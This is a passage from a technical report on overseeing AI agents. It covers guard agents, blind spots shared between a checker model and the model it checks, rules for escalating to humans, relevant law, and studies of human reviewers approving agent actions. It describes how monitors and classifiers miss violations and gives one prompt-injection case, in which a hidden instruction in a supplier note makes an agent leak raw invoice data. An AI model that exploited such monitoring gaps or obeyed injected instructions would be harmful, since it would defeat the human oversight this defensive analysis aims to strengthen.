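| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities was informative on both sets, but the simplest rule was misleading on one of them. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the correlation. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the result for all ten rules.

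Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relation among 15 newer models that forecast share returns, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score. But accuracy varied much less than coherence. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the least coherent model could lose about 100 times as much to a gambler as the most coherent one. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training.

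These correlations compare whole models, so they can help an operator choose a forecaster, but they don't show which of two conflicting forecasts is right. An agent can also be coherent without being informative. Answering 50% to every question satisfies several of the rules, and being certain of a single absurd outcome satisfies all of them.

To detect unreliable forecasts, a governance agent should ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model's answers can be more coherent when it sees the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar normally used a separate session for each question. When they gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 related questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. This may explain why most models did very well on two consistency measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which uses the probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes of an event. The governance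 agent can also test a model by adding irrelevant remarks to the questions. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the user mentioned a gut feeling of 70%.

### Repairing a conflict

The simplest repair for the insurance figures is to replace both with 12%, the nearest coherent pair. Because the true chances are coherent, this cannot increase the total squared error, but it can make one figure worse. If the true chances are 10% and 4%, the total squared error falls from 100 to 68 squared percentage points, but the 10% figure, which was right, becomes wrong. That matters if the decision depends only on the chance of a loss above 50 million.

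Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair. It made forecasts more consistent on the rule it targeted, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a language model trained to read the reasons behind related forecasts and revise the forecasts accordingly. They tested it on about 1,600 questions that a GPT-5.1 forecaster had answered after searching the web.

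| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | 100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | 100% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Trained language model | −9.3% | 83–86% |

The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate. Without the reasons, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. So when a governance agent finds a conflict, it should have someone examine the evidence behind the figures instead of just adjusting them until they agree.

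The method also depends on knowing how the questions are related. Yuan and colleagues used one language model to generate related questions and another to check the relations. They reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand, 50 for each kind of relation, and found no mistakes, but the true error rate for any one kind could still be nearly 6%. A governance agent that overlooks a difference in wording, such as a loss "in one year" versus a loss "within five years", will report a conflict where there is none.

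### Guard agents

A guard agent uses a language model to review another agent's actions. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) describe two designs that turn written requirements into explicit checks. GuardAgent writes programs that check an agent's actions against a safety request, and ShieldAgent converts regulations and platform rules into logical rules for judging each action. A person can inspect these checks before relying on them, which is harder with a model that only returns a verdict.

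The AIR system responds to incidents after an agent has acted. A developer describes an incident in plain language, such as a sensitive file being copied into an unprotected folder. After each relevant tool call, the agent examines the files and recent events to decide whether this has happened. If it has, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on coding agents, computer-use agents and agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, and more than 95% of its repairs succeeded. However, deleting a copied file is easy, and many other actions cannot be undone.

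A guard needs to let compliant actions through as well as detect violations, and one of Ray's judges stopped most ordinary requests. In AIR, a false alarm would end the task and could also create a rule that blocks compliant plans later. Even a correct alarm can produce a rule that is too broad. AIR's example rule, created after the incident with the sensitive file, blocks any plan to copy files from system folders to user folders, even if the files are harmless.

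AIR also relies on the agent to judge the results of its own actions. Examining the actual files helps, but an agent that did not recognise a file as sensitive when copying it may also miss this when checking afterwards.

### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to any check by a language model is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. For example, if an agent makes 100 errors, an independent checker might miss 20 of them, while a checker prone to the same mistakes might miss 60.

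Repeating the check may not help much. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own probability of getting past the checker. If the checker never catches 50 of 100 errors and misses each of the others 20% of the time, the first check passes 50 + 10 = 60 errors on average. Further checks can remove only the 10 that it missed by chance.

| Number of checks | Errors passed if misses are independent | Errors passed with the shared blind spot |
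|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | about 1 | about 50 |

A test that uses random or invented errors may not reveal the checker's blind spot, so the operator has to measure how often the checker misses errors that the supervised agent actually makes.

Using a model from another company to check agents' outputs does not make its errors independent of theirs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

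Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models will give the same correct answer even when the key marks it wrong. But when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, shared errors inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias. Nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes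 more like one another's. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, switching to a stronger checker may bring less independence than an operator expects.

### Making the checker more independent

A different model still helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate review sessions by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions by different models. The difference may partly reflect how many problems each model reports.

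The second model also has to be good enough at the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well a second model's reaction to an answer revealed errors. When Mistral-7B checked the much weaker OLMo-7B, the better of two measures had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B, which was nearly as accurate, the better measure had an AUROC of 0.75, lower than the 0.82 for Qwen's own uncertainty.

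Varying the form of the task can also modestly reduce how often wrong outputs share the same error, though many shared errors remain. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Two wrong translations had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases when both used the same formal language, and in 21.9% when each used a different one. On another set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

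Deterministic recomputation avoids the problem for any claim that a program can calculate. A program that adds up three orders isn't prone to repeating a language model's arithmetic mistake. It can still receive the wrong prices, so the governance agent should take them from the supplier's records, not from the message it is checking.

Claims that require judgement still need outside evidence, such as a delivery receipt or a human review. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compares two ways to use limited checking resources. Using several checkers together reduced the blind spot considerably, but each checker added another model call for every answer. Random audits against the correct answers took few resources but removed few errors. If the checker passes 60 errors, auditing a random 5% of the answers it accepts will find about three. Finding those three is still useful because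 it reveals a blind spot that the checker's agreement with the agent had hidden.

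## Which decisions go to a human, and when

When a governance agent finds that two forecasts conflict or that an order relies on a doubtful price, someone has to decide what to do. Sending every such case to a person limits the agents to the speed of their reviewers, while sending none lets harmful mistakes go ahead unless a rule happens to forbid them. Approving or refusing single actions is one way for people to exercise authority, but another is often better.

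### Four places for human authority

People can set the rules before the agents start, approve an action before it takes effect, watch the system as it runs and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards.

| Human role | What the person must know | How fast they must act | Harm they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | What agents might attempt and what harm it could do | Within days or weeks | Any harm the rules foresee |
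| Approving an action | This action, the evidence for it and the alternatives | Before waiting becomes unsafe or too costly | All harm from this action |
| Supervising with power to stop | The current state and the signs of failure | Within seconds on a road, minutes in an office | Harm that has not happened yet |
| Reviewing afterwards | The full record and the outcome | Before the time for reversal runs out | Repetition, and harm that someone can undo |

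Someone who sets a rule has plenty of time to decide but doesn't know the cases to come. A manager who caps orders at €5,000 sets the limit for thousands of orders without seeing any of them, and the cap will be wrong for some. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules for a robot outside the agent that controls it, so that people can adapt them to each setting without retraining the agent. For example, a skill that the robot may use freely in simulation can require approval on a real machine.

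Approval lets a person review the facts of a single case while all of its harm can still be avoided. But it takes a person's time for every action, including the many that are fine.

Supervision takes less effort per action, but it comes too late to prevent some harms. If an agent sends ten payments a second and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and press stop, 300 payments will have gone out. The supervisor also depends on whatever detects the fault. In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but its monitor detected only 61.3% of violations that arose while an action was under way. That detection rate is weak evidence of how real sensors would perform, because the researchers set the simulated detectors to an average sensitivity of about 60%. When conditions drifted, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared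 with 100% without the layer.

A violation that lasts gives the monitor more chances. If each check detects it with probability 0.6 and the checks are independent, three checks detect it with probability

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

This helps with a robot that slowly drifts off its path, but not with a collision that is over before the second check.

A reviewer can later reverse a wrong refund, but after a disclosure of private data, they can only help prevent the next one. The suitable human role for a kind of action therefore depends mainly on how long its harm stays reversible and whether anyone will review it within that time.

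### What makes a decision high-stakes

The obvious criterion is how much harm the action could do if it went wrong, rather than how much it usually does. Whether the action can be reversed can matter more than the size of the harm. A €20,000 transfer that the bank can recall within an hour may need less scrutiny than an email that reveals a customer's illness, provided somebody checks the transfer within that hour.

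Novelty matters because an agent's past error rate is a poor predictor of its errors on unfamiliar cases, such as the patient's question in Malomgré and Simoens's hospital example.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires an agent to answer every complaint within 24 hours, and another forbids it to send a reply before a lawyer has checked it. If no lawyer is available in that time, the agent must break one of the rules. An enforcement layer that always puts prohibitions first would hold back the reply and miss the deadline, which may not be what anyone intended. A person has to decide which rule takes priority.

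The last criterion is legal effect on a person. California's Government Code, as quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly, defines an automated decision system as high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The definition lists housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A €300 loan is a small sum for a bank, but refusing it can count as high-stakes because of the effect on the applicant.

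### When review is worth its cost

Where the harm can be expressed in money, a simple rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *m* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer fails to catch, and *c* the cost of review, including delay. Without review, the expected cost is *pL*. With review, it is *pmL* + *c*, because the reviewer misses some errors and the review costs *c* either way. Escalation is cheaper when

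*p* · *L* · (1 − *m*) > *c*.

With *p* = 0.02, *m* = 0.4 and *c* = €200, reviewing an action that could lose €500,000 prevents an expected loss of €6,000, far more than the review costs. If the action could lose only €10,000, review prevents an expected loss of €120, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even when the possible loss is 200/(0.02 × 0.6), or about €16,700.

The probability *p* should come from calibrated confidence, because an agent that underestimates its chance of error will escalate too few cases. The miss rate *m* has to come from tests of the actual reviewers. Assuming that they catch every error would lower the break-even loss to €10,000 and send them many cases where review costs more than it saves.

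The same calculation applies to a second reviewer. If two reviewers miss errors independently, the second prevents a further expected loss of *p* · *L* · *m*(1 − *m*), which is €2,400 for the larger action and €48 for the smaller one. If both read the same misleading summary, the second may prevent almost no further loss.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Suppose the rule selects 100 cases a day but the reviewers can handle only 40. They should take the cases where review prevents the most loss per minute of their time. The cost *c* of reviewing a case then includes the loss they could have prevented by reviewing another.

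### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers only ever stop wrong actions. If they also reject a share *f* of correct actions, each worth *G*, the condition becomes

*p* · *L* · (1 − *m*) > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *G*.

With *f* = 0.05 and *G* = €10,000, wrongful rejections add €490 to the cost of each review, which raises the break-even loss from about €16,700 to €57,500.

The rule also considers only reviewing an action or letting it through, but the system could refuse it instead. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of being wrong, would lose €10,000 if wrong and would gain €1,000 if correct. With the same reviewer, letting it through loses €4,500 on average and reviewing it loses €1,725, while refusing it loses nothing. The system should return an action this doubtful to the agent rather than send it to a person.

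Rights do not fit into the formula. An employee's claim to a human decision about their dismissal doesn't depend on whether the review saves the company money. Most of the loss from a wrongful dismissal falls on the employee, so a company that counted only the compensation it pays could conclude that nobody needs to review dismissals.

The rule can fail when an error would be catastrophic. If an action could lose €1 billion and the estimated chance of error is one in ten million, review prevents an expected loss of €60, so the rule lets the action through without review. But nobody can measure such a low probability directly, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would take about 30 million trials without a failure. If the true chance is one in 100,000, review prevents an expected loss of €6,000. A company that could not survive the loss also has no reason to judge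 it by its expected value. Operators should therefore keep a list of actions that always go to a person, whatever the formula gives.

### Learning when to hand over

A program can also learn from data which cases to hand to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with the part of the model that decides when to hand over. If all errors count equally, the best rule is to hand over case *x* when

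*P*(human is right | *x*) > *P*(model's best answer is right | *x*).

A model should therefore hand over a case when a person is more likely to get it right, not simply because the model is uncertain. If the model has a 60% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and the radiologist has a 50% chance, the model should keep the case. If the model has an 85% chance on another scan and the radiologist has a 95% chance, the model should hand it over.

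To learn this division, Mozannar and Sontag add "hand over" to the model's possible answers. If *q* stands for the probabilities that the model gives to its answers, the training loss on one example is

−ln *q*(correct answer) − [human right] · ln *q*(hand over),

where the bracket is 1 if the human answered this example correctly and 0 otherwise. The model is thus rewarded for handing over only on examples that the human gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best division of cases. It requires a record of human decisions on the training cases, and the division goes out of date if different people take over the work.

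*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) starts from a limit on errors instead. A language model lists possible next steps for a robot and gives each a probability. A program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past tasks so that the correct option stays on the list with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

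Suppose a user asks a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.2, the robot asks which one to use. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.95, it would go ahead without asking.

Mozannar and Sontag's rule accounts for how good the human is at each kind of case, while Ren and colleagues' guarantee depends on the human answering correctly. However, Ren and colleagues' method needs no record of the person's past decisions, and it gives the person a short list of options, which should be easier to judge than a request for approval. An overall error limit counts a spilled glass and a fire equally, so a robot that can cause both needs a stricter limit for the dangerous steps. Both methods were designed for the decisions of one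 model, not the combined effect of several.

### Thresholds for joint actions

An approval threshold has to apply to the agents' joint action. Suppose a company requires approval for any transfer above €50,000, and five agents each send €20,000 to the same supplier. Together they transfer €100,000, but no person sees any of it. The split need not be deliberate, because a coordinating agent may have divided the work into five parts.

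One solution is a shared running total. The enforcement layer escalates a transfer of *x* when

*T* + *x* > 50,000,

where *T* is the sum of related transfers that the layer has already allowed or is still holding. The first two transfers bring the total to €40,000, and the third goes to a person. *T* has to include transfers still in progress, or several agents could read the same old total, as the two purchasing agents did with their balance.

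Even then, the agents have already transferred €40,000 by the time the person sees the pattern. If the five transfers belong to one plan, the layer can prevent this by requiring the agents to submit the whole plan before they transfer anything.

Someone also has to decide which transfers are related. A total per supplier misses payments split between two suppliers with the same owner, and a daily total misses transfers spread over several days. But if the layer adds up everything the company pays, it will escalate unrelated routine bills. A record of which request led to each action, like FORGE's record of influence, helps the layer group all the transfers that came from one instruction.

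The cost rule can also give a different result when actions are grouped. Suppose ten agents each propose a €10,000 payment based on the same invoice, which has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Reviewing one payment costs €200 and prevents €120 of expected loss, so the rule escalates none of them. But one review of the invoice covers all ten payments and prevents €1,200 of expected loss. If the payments had separate invoices with independent errors, the reviewer would have to check each one, and grouping them would save little.

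In Dong's model of reinsurance, solvency, regulatory and company rules apply to joint actions, and human experts have final authority. Five contracts may each fit the company's limits but cover buildings on the same coast, so one storm could cause a loss on all five. An expert who approves them one by one could easily miss this. The request for approval should therefore show the contracts as a group, with their combined effect.

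### What happens while the human decides

A system can usually hold an order without harm while a person decides, but a robot arm carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely switch off its motors. Qin and colleagues note that physical tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system explicitly preserves its state. Their layer can respond to trouble by pausing, stopping, undoing the action or handing control to a person.

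For a shielded agent, the fallback has to keep the system inside the winning region until the person answers. The car at distance 3 and speed 3 is only permitted to brake and has no time to ask anyone. People can approve an action beforehand only if they answer before the fallback becomes unsafe or too disruptive. If a robot will reach a narrow doorway in 40 seconds and its operator may take 60 to answer, it has to slow down or ask earlier. Where neither is possible, people have to set a rule in advance.

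With several agents, one agent's fallback affects the others. A car that brakes while it waits for an answer may endanger the car behind unless that car's shield allows for the braking. In the pressure-plate example, a holder awaiting approval should stay on its plate, because the runner needs the door open. A held order that reserves €6,000 of a €10,000 budget leaves the other agents only €4,000 to spend until someone approves or rejects it.

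Requests therefore need a deadline. If an action could cause irreversible harm, the system should refuse it when nobody answers in time, because allowing it would remove human control just when reviewers are busiest. But refusal can also do harm, since the hospital's patient is still waiting to hear whether to keep taking the medicine. A better fallback there is a fixed message, checked in advance by a clinician, that lists whom to call and which symptoms need urgent care.

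The situation may also change before the human answers. If an agent proposes an order at nine and a manager approves it at three, the balance may be too low by then. The layer should check the action again after approval. It should also tie the approval to the exact amount, recipient and time, so that the agent cannot use it for a different order.

### Whether a human may overrule a shield

One reason to let a human override a shield is that the shield's assumptions may be wrong. A shield that overestimates how fast water can enter a tank will block harmless actions. The specification may also be wrong. A rule that keeps a delivery robot out of a corridor makes no sense if the robot is blocking an emergency exit and can only clear it by using that corridor. The person answerable for the result can also reasonably expect to make the final decision.

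However, the shield may account for consequences that a person does not foresee. When the car's shield stops it from speeding up near the wall, an operator who looks only one step ahead may see no reason for the block. Such cases are the main reason to have a shield, but they are also where its blocks look most unreasonable. Letting people lift blocks also means that an attacker who cannot get past the shield can try to persuade the operator instead.

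The damage may also spread to agents that nobody overruled, because their shields may rely on a promise that the override breaks. The effect is the same as when agent 2's shield failed in the two-agent example.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the person says what they object to. If the shield is based on a wrong fact, such as an incorrect inflow, they can correct the model and have a program compute a new shield, with a guarantee based on the corrected fact. If the rule is wrong, whoever is responsible for it can change it. If neither is wrong, the person is going against the calculation, and there seems to be little reason for a system to make that easy.

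An order to stop deserves more trust than an order to proceed, since stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than proceeding wrongly. But the stop must still lead to a safe state, because a car that brakes too hard in a platoon may be hit from behind. To allow for emergencies that leave no time to recompute anything, an operator could limit an override to one action, require a second person's approval where time permits, and warn the agents whose shields rely on the one overruled.

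### Who may change the rules

The agents should have no way to change the rules that govern them. A person who would gain from looser rules, such as a sales manager whose bonus depends on orders that a limit holds back, should not be able to change them alone.

Loosening a rule should require a person's approval. Software can tighten rules by itself, but the new rules should expire unless a person confirms them, because automatic rules can be too broad, as AIR's was.

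Even a correct change to a shield can be dangerous if it comes at the wrong moment. Allowing for one failed attempt to brake raised the distance the car needs at full speed from 3 to 6. If that change takes effect when the car is at distance 3 and speed 3, the new shield can't permit any action. The operator therefore has to bring the system into a state that both versions accept before switching, and the same applies to changes in contracts between agents.

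### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the marking of exams, but not the ordering of pumps, so the purchasing agents would probably fall outside the article. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

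- understand its abilities and limits and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties mainly concern supervision and the power to intervene, and do not require a person to approve every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control or asylum. The article doesn't make clear whether the power to override a system's output includes lifting a shield's block. A stop button that leaves the shield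 running seems to fit the requirement of a safe state better than one that switches everything off.

None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to cover most listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also moves machinery, including many industrial robots, to a separate regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

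Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In practice, a human often gets involved after the decision has been made.

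A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a human makes the final call. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a governance agent whose risk score reviewers nearly always follow.

California's new law on dismissals sets out in more detail what the human has to do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete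 or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over this gap. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can award further relief.

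One weakness of the law is that the reviewer may corroborate the system's output using only the data behind it, without consulting personnel files or interviewing anyone. If a faulty door scanner recorded an employee as absent, a reviewer who reads only the scanner's log will confirm the mistake. The law also covers less than a version vetoed in 2025, which would have included hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

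The main US document on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy rather than a statute. Its January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Much of the human judgment comes earlier, when senior officials conduct the reviews that many autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding, and when a commander decides to use the weapon in a given place and time. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

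Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its non-binding *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Each organisation chooses the thresholds for approval and whether they apply to one agent or to all of its agents together.

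## How well human reviewers catch errors

The earlier break-even examples assumed that reviewers miss 40% of wrong actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, and 86% approved it even though they had full authority to refuse. At that miss rate, a €200 review of an action with a 2% chance of being wrong breaks even if the error would cost about €73,500, compared with €16,700 at the 40% miss rate.

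### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a system, leads people to discount information that contradicts the system's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may overlook problems the system did not flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. For example, a manager may miss a doubled order quantity because the governance agent did not flag it, or accept a doubtful supplier because the purchasing agent recommended it.

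*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a way to separate this bias from ordinary mistakes. Researchers ask people for their own judgement, show them the system's advice, and count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement.

Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention during long periods of monitoring, especially when almost nothing goes wrong. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people pay less attention to automated channels. An inattentive manager may approve an order without reading it, whereas a manager with automation bias may read it carefully and trust the agent anyway. Better evidence on the screen could correct misplaced trust, but only if the manager reads it.

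Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that did gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. People may therefore check more carefully when the result matters to them.

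The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

### Experiments with approval requests

Anthropic develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, where they had to approve or refuse commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured.

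Testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a classifier built into Claude Code, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. But fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

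The published counts also show that a human would have added little to the classifier. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. Testers and auto mode together would have stopped 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone. People and classifiers seem to miss some of the same commands, just as language models share some errors with one another.

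Anthropic made this measurement itself and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. The announcement also doesn't include the number of safe commands the testers or the classifier stopped, so the comparison covers only misses.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request itself reveals the violation.

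Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
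| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

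Even a miss rate of 24% is probably too low an estimate for everyday work, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. The screen also needs a monitor that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have had no warning about the others.

### When people improve on the machine alone

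A person who approves an agent's actions sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems studied in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) worked this way. The paper combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

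On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the human was better at the task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. But in spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

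When agents become better at a task than their reviewers, requiring approval may therefore lower average accuracy. But average accuracy counts every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly rejects some good orders may still be worth having if they prevent one ruinous payment. These experiments were not designed to measure that.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. A typical participant had one session of about 30 tasks and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with this feedback. In studies where the AI explained its answers, the effect size *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. But no study varied the feedback experimentally, and the interval around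 0.30 includes zero.

Newer AI does not seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the studies could explain this. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the estimates may contain undetected errors.

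### What users of deployed agents do

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

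Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and intervening. The interruptions suggest that experienced users are paying attention, but not necessarily to safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic measured all these figures on its own product, and Claude classified the reasons for interrupting.

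Independent evidence also suggests that people watch actions less closely than results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

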